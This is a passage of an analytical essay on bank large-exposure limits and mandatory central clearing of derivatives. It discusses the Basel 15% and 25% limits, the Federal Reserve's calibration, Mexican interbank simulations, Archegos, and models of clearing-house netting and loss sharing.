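The simpler of the two tests is control. If one company owns more than half of the voting rights in another, the bank must treat them as connected unless it can show its supervisor exceptional reasons not to. The other test is economic interdependence, meaning that financial trouble at one company would probably cause trouble at the other. The Basel Committee lists signs that banks must consider. One company may earn at least half of its revenue from the other, or may sell much of its output to the other and have no other likely buyer. One may have guaranteed so much of the other's debt that a claim on the guarantee would probably bankrupt the guarantor.

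Suppose a bank's exposure to a car maker is 15% of its Tier 1 capital and its exposure to a parts supplier is 12%. Each is well within the limit. But if the supplier sells nearly everything to the car maker and could not find other customers, the two count as one exposure of 27%, which is over the limit.

Two companies can also be connected without doing any business with each other. If both get most of their funding from the same source and could not replace it, the bank has to combine its exposures to them. The rule therefore covers some common exposures as well as direct links, but only where the bank can identify the dependence, and only for failures among its own counterparties.

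A bank may not have the information it needs to identify economic connections between its counterparties. The Committee conceded that these connections are too varied for a rule to list them all, and it requires banks to look for them only where an exposure exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital. When the Federal Reserve proposed similar tests, most of the banks and trade groups that commented on them said the tests were highly subjective and depended on facts that a counterparty might not disclose. The Federal Reserve Board (2018) kept the tests in its final rule, but simplified the basic definition of a counterparty by relying on the groups that companies already report in their consolidated accounts.

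### What the limit does not cover

The largest exemption is for governments and central banks. A bank may hold any amount of its own government's debt without breaching the limit, but it must report large holdings to its supervisor. The Committee left government debt to a separate review. Loans between banks that are repaid the same day are also exempt, because limiting them could disrupt payments.

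Clearing houses were a harder case, because mandatory clearing would create large exposures to a few of them. In 2013 the Basel Committee set out arguments for and against limiting these exposures. A limit would reduce the damage to members if a clearing house failed. It would also encourage members to use several clearing houses, so that no single one became too big to fail. But some markets might not have enough clearing houses, and splitting the business among more of them might make the system riskier.

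A limit could weaken clearing houses. The collateral a bank posts to a clearing house can count toward the bank's exposure, so a clearing house whose members were near the limit might ask them for less collateral.

The Basel Committee exempted exposures that arise from clearing, provided that the clearing house meets international standards and has a supervisor who enforces them. Banks still have to report the amounts. The Committee promised to review the exemption by 2016, and it is still in force as of August 2026. The rules therefore cap exposures between banks but not the clearing exposures that have replaced many of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how safe clearing houses are in a crisis.

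### The reasoning behind 15%

The general limit of 25% came from the 1991 guidance and existing practice. Economists at Mexico's central bank later tested the limits in simulations and said that no public paper explained whether 25% was the right number.

In its consultation, the Committee argued that contagion does the greatest harm to society when it spreads from one G-SIB to others, and that a lower limit on exposures between G-SIBs would make this less likely. It proposed a limit of "between 10% and 15%" of capital, but gave no calculation or other explanation for those two figures. The final standard adopted the more lenient figure, 15%.

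The Federal Reserve Board published a calculation of the limit in *Calibrating the Single-Counterparty Credit Limit between Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2016), nearly two years after the Basel standard had set the number.

The Board began with the 25% ceiling that Congress had written into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It then asked how small a loan from one systemically important institution to another would have to be to carry no more risk for the lender than a loan of 25% of its capital to an ordinary company. The Board argued that loans between such institutions are riskier because the two have similar businesses and sources of funding, so whatever damages the borrower has probably damaged the lender as well.

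To measure that similarity, the Board used the prices of credit default swaps from 2006 to 2015. These prices rise when investors think a default has become more likely. The Board compared weekly price changes within the 78 possible pairs of 13 systemically important institutions, and between each of the 13 and 256 other companies. The average correlation was 0.67 between two systemically important institutions and 0.50 between one of them and another company. At the 90th percentile, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.67. The Board concluded that the difference was about 0.2 and used correlations of 0.85 and 0.65 in its model.

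The model contains one bank, with assets worth 1 and capital of 0.10. It makes a single large loan and holds the rest of its assets in a diversified portfolio. The standard deviation of the loan's value is 9%, and that of the portfolio's value is 3%. The bank counts as failed when its capital falls below 4.5% of its assets, because lenders tend to desert a bank well before its capital runs out. The bank reaches this threshold when its assets lose about 5.8% of their value.

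The Board found the answer by simulation, but a short formula comes close to it. If the loan makes up a share a of the bank's assets, and ρ is its correlation with the rest, the variance of the bank's assets is approximately

σ² = [(1 − a) × 0.03]² + 2ρ × (1 − a) × 0.03 × a × 0.09 + (a × 0.09)²

A loan of 25% of capital is 2.5% of assets (a = 0.025). With a correlation of 0.65, σ is about 3.08%, and the bank's chance of failing is slightly more than 1%. With a correlation of 0.85, the bank has the same σ, and so about the same chance of failing, when the loan is about 16% of capital (a = 0.016). The Board's simulation gave roughly 17%.

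The matching limit depends heavily on the correlation. It was about 23% at a correlation of 0.70 and about 13% at 0.99. The Federal Reserve Board treated this as a reasonable range and settled on 15%, a little below its central estimate. It chose a lower figure because the failure of several systemically important institutions would do far more harm than the failure of one, and because the model did not include the knock-on effects that might follow.

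The model in this procedure calculates only the chance that one lender fails. It does not include a second bank or estimate losses across a network. The Board said it had left these wider effects out of the calculation, and it considered them only as a reason to round down.

The calculation has two other weaknesses, even as a model of a single bank. First, the loan in it practically never defaults. With a standard deviation of 9%, losing half of its value would take a fall of nearly eight standard deviations. Yet the limit is meant to protect a bank from the sudden failure of its counterparty, and the Basel standard assumes that the bank then loses the whole loan. Second, because the model includes only ordinary fluctuations, the limit makes very little difference. By the approximation above, cutting the loan from 25% to 15% of capital lowers the bank's chance of failing from about 1.3% to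 about 1.2%.

The model also assumes that any money the bank does not lend to the other institution goes into its diversified portfolio. But elsewhere in the paper, the Board reassured banks that they could move any excess to other systemically important institutions still under the limit, in which case that money would not go into the diversified portfolio. Splitting one loan to a large bank into two loans to similar large banks hardly changes the correlation with the lender's other assets or the lender's chance of failing.

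The paper supports a lower limit on loans between large banks than on their loans to other companies, but the choice of 15% rather than 12% or 20% remained a judgement. Throughout the sample, large banks' fortunes moved together more closely than those of banks and other companies. The Board noted a gap in this evidence, since none of the 13 institutions defaulted in those years and government rescues affected the prices.

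### The limits in national law

Earlier American limits on lending to one borrower often left out derivatives and applied to individual banks, not to the groups that owned them. The 2018 rule covers whole groups and most kinds of exposure. As in the Basel standard, the limits are 25% and 15% of Tier 1 capital. The 15% limit applies to an American G-SIB's exposure to another G-SIB or to a non-bank institution that the Federal Reserve supervises.

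Some commenters on the proposal thought the lower limit unnecessary after so many other reforms, while others thought it still allowed far too much exposure. The Federal Reserve Board kept the lower limit, but the rule applies to fewer banks than the Board first planned because Congress had raised the general threshold from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The two percentages appear unchanged as of late 2026.

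The EU amended its rules in 2019 and has applied the new version since June 2021. The Basel Committee judged them "largely compliant" as of March 2022, the second-highest grade. The main shortcoming concerned the limit on exposures in the trading book, which holds the positions a bank intends to trade.

Britain's rules descend from the same EU regulation. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, moved them into its own rulebook in January 2022, according to its consultation paper *CP14/24* (2024). In that paper, the PRA proposed adopting the rest of the Basel standard. One change would end banks' option to exceed the limits for trading exposures to outside parties, according to Slaughter and May's *PRA's consultation on amendments to the UK large exposures regime*. A first set of amendments, in the PRA's *PS14/25* (2025), was due to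 take effect on 1 January 2026.

### Counting failures

Counting how many counterparties must fail before a bank does shows what the two percentages mean in practice. Suppose a bank has Tier 1 capital of 100, has lent the maximum to each of several other banks, and recovers nothing when one of them fails.

If a bank has capital of 100 and an exposure of 25 to each of several other banks, four simultaneous failures cost it 100 and use up all its capital. If each exposure is 15, six failures cost it 90 and leave it with 10, and a seventh uses up the rest.

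No bank can keep operating until its capital reaches zero, though. If this one can lose only half of its Tier 1 capital before it breaches its regulatory minimum, two failures at 25 each would use up that half. At 15 each, three failures would cost it 45, and it would breach the minimum on the fourth. The bank in the Federal Reserve's model can lose slightly more, about 58% of its capital.

| Share of Tier 1 capital the bank can lose | Failures needed at 25% each | Failures needed at 15% each |
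|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 7 |
| 58% | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |

Under the lower limit, the bank can therefore survive three more failures than under the higher one if it can use all its capital, two more if it can use half, and one more in the case between them. Under either limit, one failure alone cannot cause the bank to fail in any of these cases. This guarantee requires no estimate of how likely failures are, but it holds only if the bank's capital is intact when the first failure happens and the bank has no other losses at the time.

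The rule caps each exposure but not their sum. A G-SIB that has lent 15% of its Tier 1 capital to each of ten others complies, although together they owe it 150% of that capital. The limit therefore offers little protection against a common shock that hits all ten at once.

A failure also lowers the limit on the bank's remaining exposures. After one loss of 15, the bank has capital of 85, and its other loans of 15 each are now 17.6% of that, which puts it over the limit with every surviving G-SIB to which it has lent the maximum. If it complies promptly, it calls in money from other large banks during a crisis, which is how the runs in the network models begin. The Basel Committee seems to have foreseen something like this, because its standard says that supervisors may have to accept a breach of an interbank limit after the event in stressed conditions.

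### Testing the limits on Mexican data

Before setting the general 25% limit, the Basel Committee had information suggesting that only a small number of exposures to private counterparties exceeded it. The data were incomplete and came from countries that measured exposures differently, so the Committee planned a fuller study. If the early information was right, the limit mostly wrote existing practice into law. Few exposures would have to be reduced at the start, but the limit would still stop banks from building up larger ones in future. The information does not show how many exposures between G-SIBs exceeded 15%.

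Mexico offered a better test because its limit on lending between banks was 100% of Tier 1 capital, so a cap of 25% would be a real change, and its central bank had records of what each bank owed each of the others. Bátiz-Zuk, López-Gallo and colleagues (2016) used these records to simulate tighter limits in *Calibrating limits for large interbank exposures from a system-wide perspective*. In their simulations, lower limits on lending between the largest banks reduced contagion, but tighter limits could also increase it, depending on where banks moved their lending.

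A 2013 draft of the paper explains how this happens, though its figures may differ from the published ones. Batiz-Zuk and colleagues took daily data on 40 banks from 2008 to 2012 and treated the seven largest as systemically important. They simulated the failure of each bank in turn, assumed that its lenders recovered nothing, and counted any lender whose capital ratio fell below 8% as having failed too. They reported results for the worst day in the sample.

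Under the existing limit, five of the 40 initial failures spread to other banks. In the worst case, the banks that failed as a result held 18% of the system's assets. With a limit of 25%, no failures spread. But Mexican banks had unusually high capital, with an average ratio of nearly 16%, so the economists repeated the test after cutting every bank's ratio to 10.5%, and found that a 25% limit was no longer enough to prevent contagion.

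The results then depended on what banks did with the money they could no longer lend to their usual borrowers. The economists tried three assumptions. In the first, banks deposited the excess at the central bank, outside the network. In the second, they offered it to other banks they already lent to, as far as the limits allowed, and deposited the rest. In the third, they did the same but lent the rest to any bank with room under the limit, including banks they had never dealt with.

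| After the shock to capital, with a 25% limit for all banks | Excess left at the central bank | Excess lent to familiar banks first | Excess lent wherever there is room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between banks | 263 | 467 | 902 |
| Initial failures that spread | 7 | 11 | 14 |

The worst case destroyed 27% of the system's assets when the lending above the cap left the network, and 44% when banks lent that money wherever the cap left room. The cap had then replaced a few large links with many smaller ones, which spread losses to banks that were previously out of reach. This trade-off, also seen in Gai and Kapadia's model, appeared here in a network built from real loans.

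Under the first two assumptions, a stricter limit on lending between the seven largest banks cut the worst-case loss to 2% of assets when the excess went to the central bank and 5% when it went to familiar borrowers. Under the third assumption the effect was erratic, with a worst-case loss of 44% of assets at a limit of 20%, 19% at 15%, and 44% again at 10%. A large bank that failed at the other two limits narrowly survived at 15%, so the lower loss is not evidence that 15% is the ideal limit.

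A limit of 10% on all lending between banks eliminated contagion under every assumption, but it would also have been the most disruptive option. Before the shock to capital, 45% of all interbank lending by value was above that limit. Small Mexican banks have little capital and lend heavily relative to it, so even a 25% limit would have greatly reduced how much they could borrow from one another. The economists favoured stricter limits for the largest banks only.

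The finding that contagion falls when large banks lend less to each other is fairly secure, because it follows from the failure condition. However, the simulations assume that a limit would reduce this lending and don't test whether it would. They also leave out bank runs and falling prices, and cover a national system where no G-SIB is headquartered.

None of this is evidence about what the 15% limit has done since it came into force. The Committee's argument was qualitative, the Federal Reserve modelled a single bank, and the Mexican study is a simulation. No study cited here compares actual outcomes with and without the limit. Such a comparison would be difficult because the same few banks became subject to higher capital requirements and mandatory clearing in the same decade, and any of these changes could have altered how much they lent to each other.

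### Archegos

The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 showed how a concentration can build up without any bank having to break the limit. Archegos, which invested Bill Hwang's fortune, bet on the shares of a few companies through swaps with several large banks. In such a swap, the bank pays the client if the share price rises, and the client pays the bank if it falls. The bank usually buys the shares itself, so price changes don't affect its profit as long as the client pays.

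When the shares fell, Archegos could not pay. The banks were left holding the same few shares and sold them into a falling market. Together they lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse, roughly a tenth of its Tier 1 capital.

That loss was well below 25%. The limit did not fail at its own purpose, since a counterparty collapsed and none of its banks failed with it that spring. But the limit did not prevent what happened either. Under the Basel method, the exposure on a swap is what the client owes at current prices plus a standard allowance for future changes, less collateral. This measured exposure can be modest while prices are high, even if the position behind it is enormous. The bank's own holding of the shares also looks harmless because the swap offsets it, but that offset disappears if the client defaults.

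The limit also applies to each bank separately. Each bank could see its own dealings with Archegos, but none could see that the others had made the same bet with the same client. The combined position was so large that the shares were hard to sell. A lower percentage limit would not have revealed the combined position; someone would have had to add up the positions across all the banks, using something like Haldane's map of the network.

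## Mandatory central clearing of derivatives

Mandatory clearing replaces direct links between banks with links to a clearing house, whereas exposure limits make the largest links smaller. It applies to derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as an interest rate or the cost of insuring against a default. Before the crisis, banks and their clients mostly agreed these contracts directly with each other, or "over the counter". Under a commitment that G20 leaders made in 2009, standardized derivatives must pass through a clearing house.

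Haldane supported clearing because it would reduce uncertainty about who might fail. Much of the later debate was about the more basic question of whether clearing makes exposures smaller at all.

### From a chain of contracts to a hub

A clearing house enters a trade through novation. The traders' original contract ends and two new ones replace it, in which the clearing house buys from the seller and sells to the buyer (Cox, Garvin and Kelly, 2013, *Central Counterparty Links and Clearing System Exposures*). Neither trader then depends on the other to pay.

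The legal scholar Richard Squire used a chain of three firms to show the effect in *Clearinghouses and the Rapid Resolution of Bankrupt Financial Firms* (2013). Firm A owes firm B $100, and B owes firm C $100.

| Firm | Direct contracts | After novation | After netting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Owes B 100 | Owes the clearing house 100 | Owes the clearing house 100 |
| B | Has a claim of 100 on A and owes C 100 | Has a claim of 100 on the clearing house and owes it 100 | Owes nothing and has no claim |
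| C | Has a claim of 100 on B | Has a claim of 100 on the clearing house | Has a claim of 100 on the clearing house |

B's two positions cancel, so it drops out of the chain. This is multilateral netting, which offsets debts among more than two parties. C no longer loses anything directly if B fails, but the clearing house still depends on A to pay, and C depends on the clearing house.

The firms need a hub to do this because of bankruptcy law. In the United States, a creditor may set off what it owes a failed firm against what the firm owes it, but only if both debts are between the same two parties. If B fails while the contracts are direct, A must pay its $100 to B's bankruptcy trustee, and C must share B's assets with B's other creditors. After novation, the hub is B's counterparty on both contracts, so the two debts can cancel.

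### Margin and the default fund

A clearing house buys exactly as much as it sells. When prices change, it collects from the members who lost money and pays the members who gained, so it loses money only if a member fails to pay.

Members pay for their losses in cash at least once a day. These payments, called variation margin, stop large unpaid losses from building up. But if a member defaults, the clearing house has to replace or hedge that member's positions, and it may lose money if prices move before it finishes. Initial margin is meant to cover this loss. Pirrong, an economist at the University of Houston, explains in *A Bill of Goods* that clearing houses set initial margin high enough to cover the loss with very high probability, such as 99.7%.

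If a defaulting member's margin does not cover the loss, the other members share the rest, usually through a default fund they have all paid into. Many clearing houses can then demand a further contribution, typically as large as the original one. Suppose a clearing house holds initial margin of 100 from a member that defaults. It also has a default fund of 80, the right to ask members for another 80, and capital of 10.

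| Source of money | Available | Used for a loss of 150 | Used for a loss of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defaulter's initial margin | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Default fund | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Further contributions from members | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| The clearing house's own capital | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Loss that nobody covers | | 0 | 30 |

In the last column, the clearing house itself defaults. Some clearing houses use part of their own capital earlier in this order.

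### When clearing increases exposure

The chain of three firms involves only one kind of contract, but real dealers trade several kinds with each other and can already offset them. Suppose dealer A stands to lose $100 million on credit default swaps if dealer B fails, while B stands to lose $150 million on interest-rate swaps if A fails. After netting, B has an exposure of $50 million to A, and A has none to B. If a clearing house takes over only the credit default swaps, B's exposure to A rises to $150 million, and A gains an exposure of $100 million to the clearing house.

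Clearing one class of derivatives therefore adds netting across dealers within that class but removes netting between that class and the others. Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, worked out which effect is larger. Their model has N dealers, all of whom trade with one another in K classes of derivatives. The amount one dealer will owe another in each class is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, σ, for every class. These amounts are independent across classes. They measured each dealer's expected exposure to all its counterparties, after netting but before counting collateral.

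It is convenient to use the expected exposure between two dealers in a single class, σ/√(2π), as the unit. Without clearing, a dealer nets all K classes with each of its N − 1 counterparties. Independent risks partly cancel, so exposure to each counterparty grows with the square root of the number of classes, and the total is

(N − 1) × √K

If a clearing house takes over one class, the dealer has K − 1 classes left to net with each counterparty. In the cleared class it nets across all N − 1 counterparties at once. The total becomes

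(N − 1) × √(K − 1) + √(N − 1)

The second total is smaller than the first only if

K < N² / [4 × (N − 1)]

For 12 dealers, the right-hand side is about 3.3.

| Classes of derivatives | Exposure without clearing | Exposure with one class cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 24.6 | 25.3 |

The new exposure to the clearing house is 3.3 in every row. Removing one class lowers a dealer's total exposure to the other 11 dealers by 4.6 when there are two classes, but by only 2.9 when there are four, because the fourth class was already offsetting much of the risk in the other three.

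Clearing is more attractive when there are more dealers, because the clearing house can net across more of them. Clearing one of two classes of derivatives reduces exposure only if there are at least seven dealers, and clearing one of four only if there are at least 15.

Even where total exposure falls, it becomes more concentrated. With 12 dealers and two classes of derivatives, a dealer's expected exposure to each other dealer is 1.4 before clearing, while its expected exposure to the clearing house afterwards is 3.3.

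### Several clearing houses

Netting also suffers when different clearing houses handle different classes. A dealer may owe money at one and have a claim on another, but it cannot offset the two. Duffie and Zhu showed that separate clearing houses always leave dealers with more exposure than a single one clearing the same classes. Their formulas give these results for 12 dealers and four classes:

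| Arrangement | Expected exposure per dealer |
|---|---|
| No clearing | 22.0 |
| One class cleared | 22.4 |
| Two classes cleared, in separate clearing houses | 22.2 |
| Two classes cleared, in one clearing house | 20.2 |
| All four classes cleared, in four clearing houses | 13.3 |
| All four classes cleared, in one clearing house | 6.6 |

In the model, clearing two classes of derivatives through separate clearing houses produces slightly more exposure than clearing none, while clearing both through one clearing house produces clearly less. Clearing all four classes reduces exposure even if each has its own clearing house. The added exposure comes mostly from clearing only a small part of the market, rather than from clearing itself.

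Dividing one class between regions has a similar drawback. In a 2009 draft of the paper, Duffie and Zhu showed that if one clearing house for a class reduces exposure, adding a second for the same class never reduces it further. European and American authorities were then considering separate clearing houses for credit default swaps. Cox and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Heller and Vause that merging three regional clearing houses would cut the initial margin large dealers must post by 25%. Merging clearing houses for interest-rate swaps and credit default swaps would cut margin by a similar percentage again.

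Law and commercial interests make such mergers unlikely, so Cox and colleagues studied links between clearing houses. A link lets a firm clear all its trades at one clearing house, even when its trading partners use another. Firms recover some of the lost netting, but the clearing houses become exposed to each other. In their model, which extends Duffie and Zhu's, the gain from netting outweighed the new exposures in most plausible cases. But the model leaves out contagion, and one clearing house's failure could spread directly to another through a link.

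The 2009 draft also applied the model to a clearing house for credit default swaps that eight dealers were developing with the exchange company ICE. Duffie and Zhu calculated that it would reduce exposure only if the swaps accounted for at least 88% as much expected exposure between dealers as all their other derivatives combined. With 26 dealers the threshold fell to about 42%, and Duffie and Zhu doubted that the swaps reached even that. Dealers had also been shrinking the market by cancelling offsetting contracts in bulk, a practice known as compression, and had cut exposures on credit default swaps to roughly half their mid-2008 level.

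Duffie and Zhu warned that their model was too simple to give reliable magnitudes. It treats exposures to a clearing house and to a dealer as equally risky, although a clearing house may be much better protected and would do far more damage if it failed. It also leaves out knock-on defaults, which were the main reason for wanting clearing houses. But the direction of its results was still useful. They gave regulators who wanted clearing to reduce exposures reason to start with the largest classes of derivatives and to keep the number of clearing houses small, and they were available seven months before the G20 made its commitment.

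### Unequal classes and uneven networks

Cont and Kokholm (2014) relaxed the assumptions that classes of derivatives are equally risky and independent, neither of which holds in practice. They also simulated exposures that do not follow a normal distribution. Garratt and Zimmerman (2015) cite these simulations in *Does Central Clearing Reduce Counterparty Risk in Realistic Financial Networks?* as evidence that Duffie and Zhu's conclusions may depend on the distribution of exposures.

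In the example of 12 dealers and four classes, the effect of clearing also depends heavily on other assumptions, such as how risky each class is. If one class is three times as risky as each of the others, total exposure without clearing is 38.1. Clearing the risky class lowers it to 29.0, but clearing one of the less risky classes raises it to 39.8.

Correlation can reverse the result too. Suppose the classes are equally risky again, but a dealer's gain or loss with a given counterparty in one class has a correlation of 0.1 with its gain or loss in each of the others. Its positions with that counterparty then offset each other less well, so losing netting across classes adds less exposure. Clearing one class now lowers total exposure from 25.1 to 24.2, whereas with independent classes, clearing raised exposure from 22.0 to 22.4. A correlation this small would be hard to rule out in practice,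 which is a good reason not to treat the threshold of 3.3 as an estimate for any real market.

Garratt and Zimmerman changed the shape of the network. Duffie and Zhu had assumed that every dealer trades with every other, but real markets have hubs. If S is the number of trading partners a randomly chosen firm has, and E stands for the average, clearing one class reduces expected exposure only if

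√K + √(K − 1) < E[S] / E[√S]

When everyone trades with everyone else, the right-hand side is √(N − 1), which gives Duffie and Zhu's condition. The right-hand side is smaller when links depend on a few hubs.

In an extreme case, one dealer trades two classes of derivatives with 12 clients, who don't trade with each other. The left-hand side is 2.4 and the right-hand side is about 1.6, so clearing one class increases total exposure. The dealer's exposure falls from 17.0 to 15.5 because it can now net across its clients. But each client has only one counterparty, so it gains no netting from clearing and can no longer offset its two contracts with the dealer. Its exposure rises from 1.4 to 2.0. The total for all 13 firms rises from 33.9 to 39.5.

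Garratt and Zimmerman found the same problem in scale-free networks, where a few firms have very many links and new firms tend to link to well-connected ones. In these networks, clearing a single class of derivatives always raised expected exposure, however many firms there were. In networks with a core of dealers and a periphery of clients, clearing raised expected exposure when the network was small but lowered it beyond a certain size.

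They also calculated how much exposures vary around the average. Clearing can reduce this variation even when it raises the average, and a cautious firm might accept that trade-off. If dealers are less cautious than society would like, regulators may have a reason to require clearing that dealers would not choose themselves.

The earlier models' warning about hubs therefore applies in an unexpected way, because a new hub brings a smaller netting benefit to a market that already has hubs.

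### Who gains when members share losses

Total exposure does not measure who pays when a member defaults. In *Loss Sharing in Central Clearinghouses*, Kubitza, Pelizzon and Getmansky Sherman (2023) started from firms' actual portfolios, whereas Duffie and Zhu had treated positions as random. They found that the benefit of clearing depends mainly on how one-sided a firm's portfolio is. A dealer that buys from some clients and sells to others has many positions to offset, but a pension fund that only buys protection has few and may face more counterparty risk with clearing than without it.

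Clearing houses usually share losses in proportion to the risk of each member's net position, so a member whose purchases and sales largely offset pays little relative to its trading volume. Suppose two surviving members, a dealer and a fund, have to cover a loss of 30. The dealer has bought 100 contracts and sold 90, and the fund has bought 20. Their net positions are 10 and 20, so the dealer pays 10 and the fund pays 20, although the dealer traded more than nine times as much. If they shared the loss by total volume, the dealer would pay about 27 and the fund about 3.

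In the model, a rule based partly on net positions and partly on volume can give all firms the same benefit. Yet a clearing house that wants to maximize its fees may prefer the usual rule, because dealers with balanced portfolios will pay more for clearing under a rule that favours them. Kubitza and colleagues think this helps explain why few pension funds, insurers or industrial companies become members. Those that do clear mostly do so as clients of a member, which limits their share of any losses.

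An earlier version, Kubitza, Pelizzon and Getmansky (2018), *Pitfalls of Central Clearing*, gave more attention to systematic risk, meaning shocks that move many prices together. Firms tend to default in bad economic conditions, when asset prices are low. If a firm's positions all gain in those conditions, it is owed the most when its counterparties are most likely to fail, and it has few losing positions to offset its claims. The models suggest that a one-sided portfolio benefits least from netting in such a crisis, which is when clearing is meant to protect firms.

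### Whether clearing reduces risk or moves it

Pirrong made a more fundamental objection. Even when clearing reduces exposures on derivatives, he argued, the losses go to someone else.

To illustrate, suppose B in Squire's three-firm example also has $200 in other assets and owes $300 to lenders outside the clearing house. If the contracts are direct and B fails, A pays its $100 to B's trustee, who has $300 to divide among claims of $400, so every creditor receives 75 cents on the dollar. With clearing, A's $100 goes through the clearing house to C, and the outside lenders share only the remaining $200.

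| Creditor | Claim on B | Receives with direct contracts | Receives with clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| B's other lenders | 300 | 225 | 200 |
| Total | 400 | 300 | 300 |

Clearing has moved $25 from the other lenders to C without reducing the total loss. Collateral has a similar effect, because no one else can claim the assets that B has pledged to the clearing house. Pirrong pointed out that the other lenders may include money market funds, whose own investors can withdraw at short notice. Clearing therefore makes derivatives traders less likely to run from a weak bank but gives its other lenders more reason to do so. He considered it almost impossible to know whether this makes the system safer.

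Squire accepted that netting moves losses between creditors, but argued that clearing gets them paid faster. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the trustee cannot pay unsecured creditors until all the failed firm's debts have been identified and confirmed, but the clearing house can pay C immediately. Clearing also leaves the trustee fewer contracts to sort out, so the outside lenders should get their money sooner too. A solvent bank can fail for lack of cash, so earlier payment may prevent some failures even if no creditor receives more in the end. In Squire's view, setting off debts helps even if the clearing house is insolvent, because its solvent members do not have to pay cash into the estates of failed ones.

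Squire's argument is a good answer to the claim that clearing only redistributes losses. It does not show that the outside lenders are better off on balance, since they receive their money earlier but get less of it. Squire did not claim to have settled the matter, and he acknowledged that clearing has other drawbacks.

### From credit risk to liquidity risk

A firm that clears its derivatives is less likely to lose money when a counterparty defaults, but it has to find cash quickly when prices move against it. Pirrong emphasized how little time it has, usually an hour to meet a margin call made during the day and until early the next morning to meet an end-of-day call. A firm that misses the deadline is in default, even if its assets are worth more than its debts.

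Even a hedged firm can run out of cash. A firm that owns bonds may use swaps to protect itself against a fall in their price. If the price rises, the firm loses money on the swaps. The gain on the bonds may cover that loss in full, but the clearing house requires cash the same day, and the gain provides no cash until the firm sells the bonds or borrows against them.

Initial margin can add to the strain even without any losses. Suppose daily price changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, and the clearing house requires enough margin to cover one day's loss with 99.7% probability. The margin is then about 2.75% of the position. If the standard deviation doubles, so does the margin, and a member with a $1 billion position has to find another $27.5 million, perhaps on a day when many other members also need cash. Some may sell assets, so the clearing house's own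 safety rule can trigger the kind of fire sale described in the network models. Those sales make prices more volatile, which can increase margin again.

A 2013 study by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization of central banks, argued in reply that variation margin should have little effect on the overall demand for collateral, because one firm receives what another pays. Pirrong answered that the losers need cash before anyone lends the winners' gains back to them, and that in a crisis the winners may not want to lend. His answer is convincing, because firms demand margin to avoid giving their counterparties unlimited credit.

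Squire also defended central clearing by arguing that a clearing house, which follows mechanical rules, asks a firm for more collateral only when the value of its cleared positions has fallen. Traders dealing directly with a weak firm may instead demand more because they have heard rumours about it, which is a kind of run. His argument describes variation margin well but does not answer the objection to initial margin, which can rise with volatility even for a member that has lost nothing.

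Pirrong also expected firms to borrow the collateral they needed. A firm that owns only low-quality bonds can temporarily exchange them for cash or better securities through repo, the form of collateralized borrowing that became fragile in 2008. He cited Mello and Parsons's argument that a derivative without collateral is equivalent to one with collateral plus a credit line from the counterparty. If a rule requires collateral, the firm can ask its counterparty for the credit line, and the total amount of credit does not change.

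These objections are partly about margin in general. Under standards regulators agreed in 2013, many derivatives outside clearing houses need margin too, so a firm cannot avoid the demand for cash by keeping its contracts bilateral. Pirrong accepted that margin calls can also cause trouble in bilateral markets, but his specific complaint about clearing was that it subjects far more contracts to strict deadlines.

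### The weak points of the hub

The default fund suffers large losses only if several members fail at about the same time, which is most likely when the surviving members are also in trouble. That is when they can least afford further contributions, and the largest banks may have to pay several clearing houses at once. Pirrong compared default funds to the top-rated slices of mortgage securities before 2008, which were also safe except in a general crisis.

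He also doubted that clearing houses would protect anyone but their members. When they raise margins in a crisis, they may shift risk to the rest of the financial system. Clearing houses know the risks of the contracts they clear but much less about how their decisions affect other markets.

Clearing houses also tend to set margin based on a member's position, with little regard for the rest of its balance sheet. Two banks with the same swaps may post the same margin even if one has much more debt. The weaker bank then posts too little for the risk it brings, and any bank can take on more risk elsewhere without posting more margin. But requiring more margin from weak banks is also risky, because a bank that has just lost its good credit rating would have to find extra collateral immediately.

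Pirrong showed that smaller exposures on derivatives, a common argument for mandatory clearing, are not enough to prove that the financial system is safer. He did not show that mandatory clearing has made the system more dangerous, because most of the effects he described could raise or lower risk, and he had no estimate of their size.

### What the mandates require

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let regulators require clearing for swaps. The European Union followed in 2012 with the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), which made clearing mandatory for certain over-the-counter derivatives. Kubitza and colleagues note that the rules adopted after the crisis require clearing houses to share losses among their members but let the clearing houses choose the formula.

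The mandates cannot cover every derivative, because a clearing house has to be able to value a contract and replace it quickly if a member defaults. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Credit Default Swap Clearing Plan Won't Work*, an article about Duffie and Zhu's first draft, pointed out that most of AIG's credit default swaps were not standard. No clearing house would have accepted them even if one had existed. The mandate would therefore not have covered most of AIG's swaps, although AIG was the best-known argument for it. Contracts like these fall under separate rules for margin and capital.

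Interest-rate contracts at clearing houses had a gross market value of $8.2 trillion in the first half of 2022, compared with only $104 billion for foreign-exchange contracts, according to BIS statistics that Kubitza and colleagues cite. This pattern is closer to the favourable case in the models, in which clearing starts with the largest and riskiest class, than to the eight-dealer proposal that Duffie and Zhu criticized in 2009.

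These amounts don't show how much clearing the mandates caused. Even a rise in the share of contracts cleared would need careful interpretation, because novation replaces one contract with two, while netting and compression reduce the count.

Four for-profit companies (LCH, CME, Eurex and ICE) handle nearly all cleared trades in dollar and euro interest-rate and credit derivatives. This concentration preserves more netting than many small clearing houses would, but it leaves the market heavily dependent on these four companies.

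Whether firms would clear without a mandate is less certain. Kubitza and colleagues report that a 2018 evaluation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, concluded that the reforms together encourage firms to clear. Kubitza and colleagues contrast this with a 2017 study by Ghamami and Glasserman, who found that the cost of margin probably outweighs the benefits of clearing in practice.

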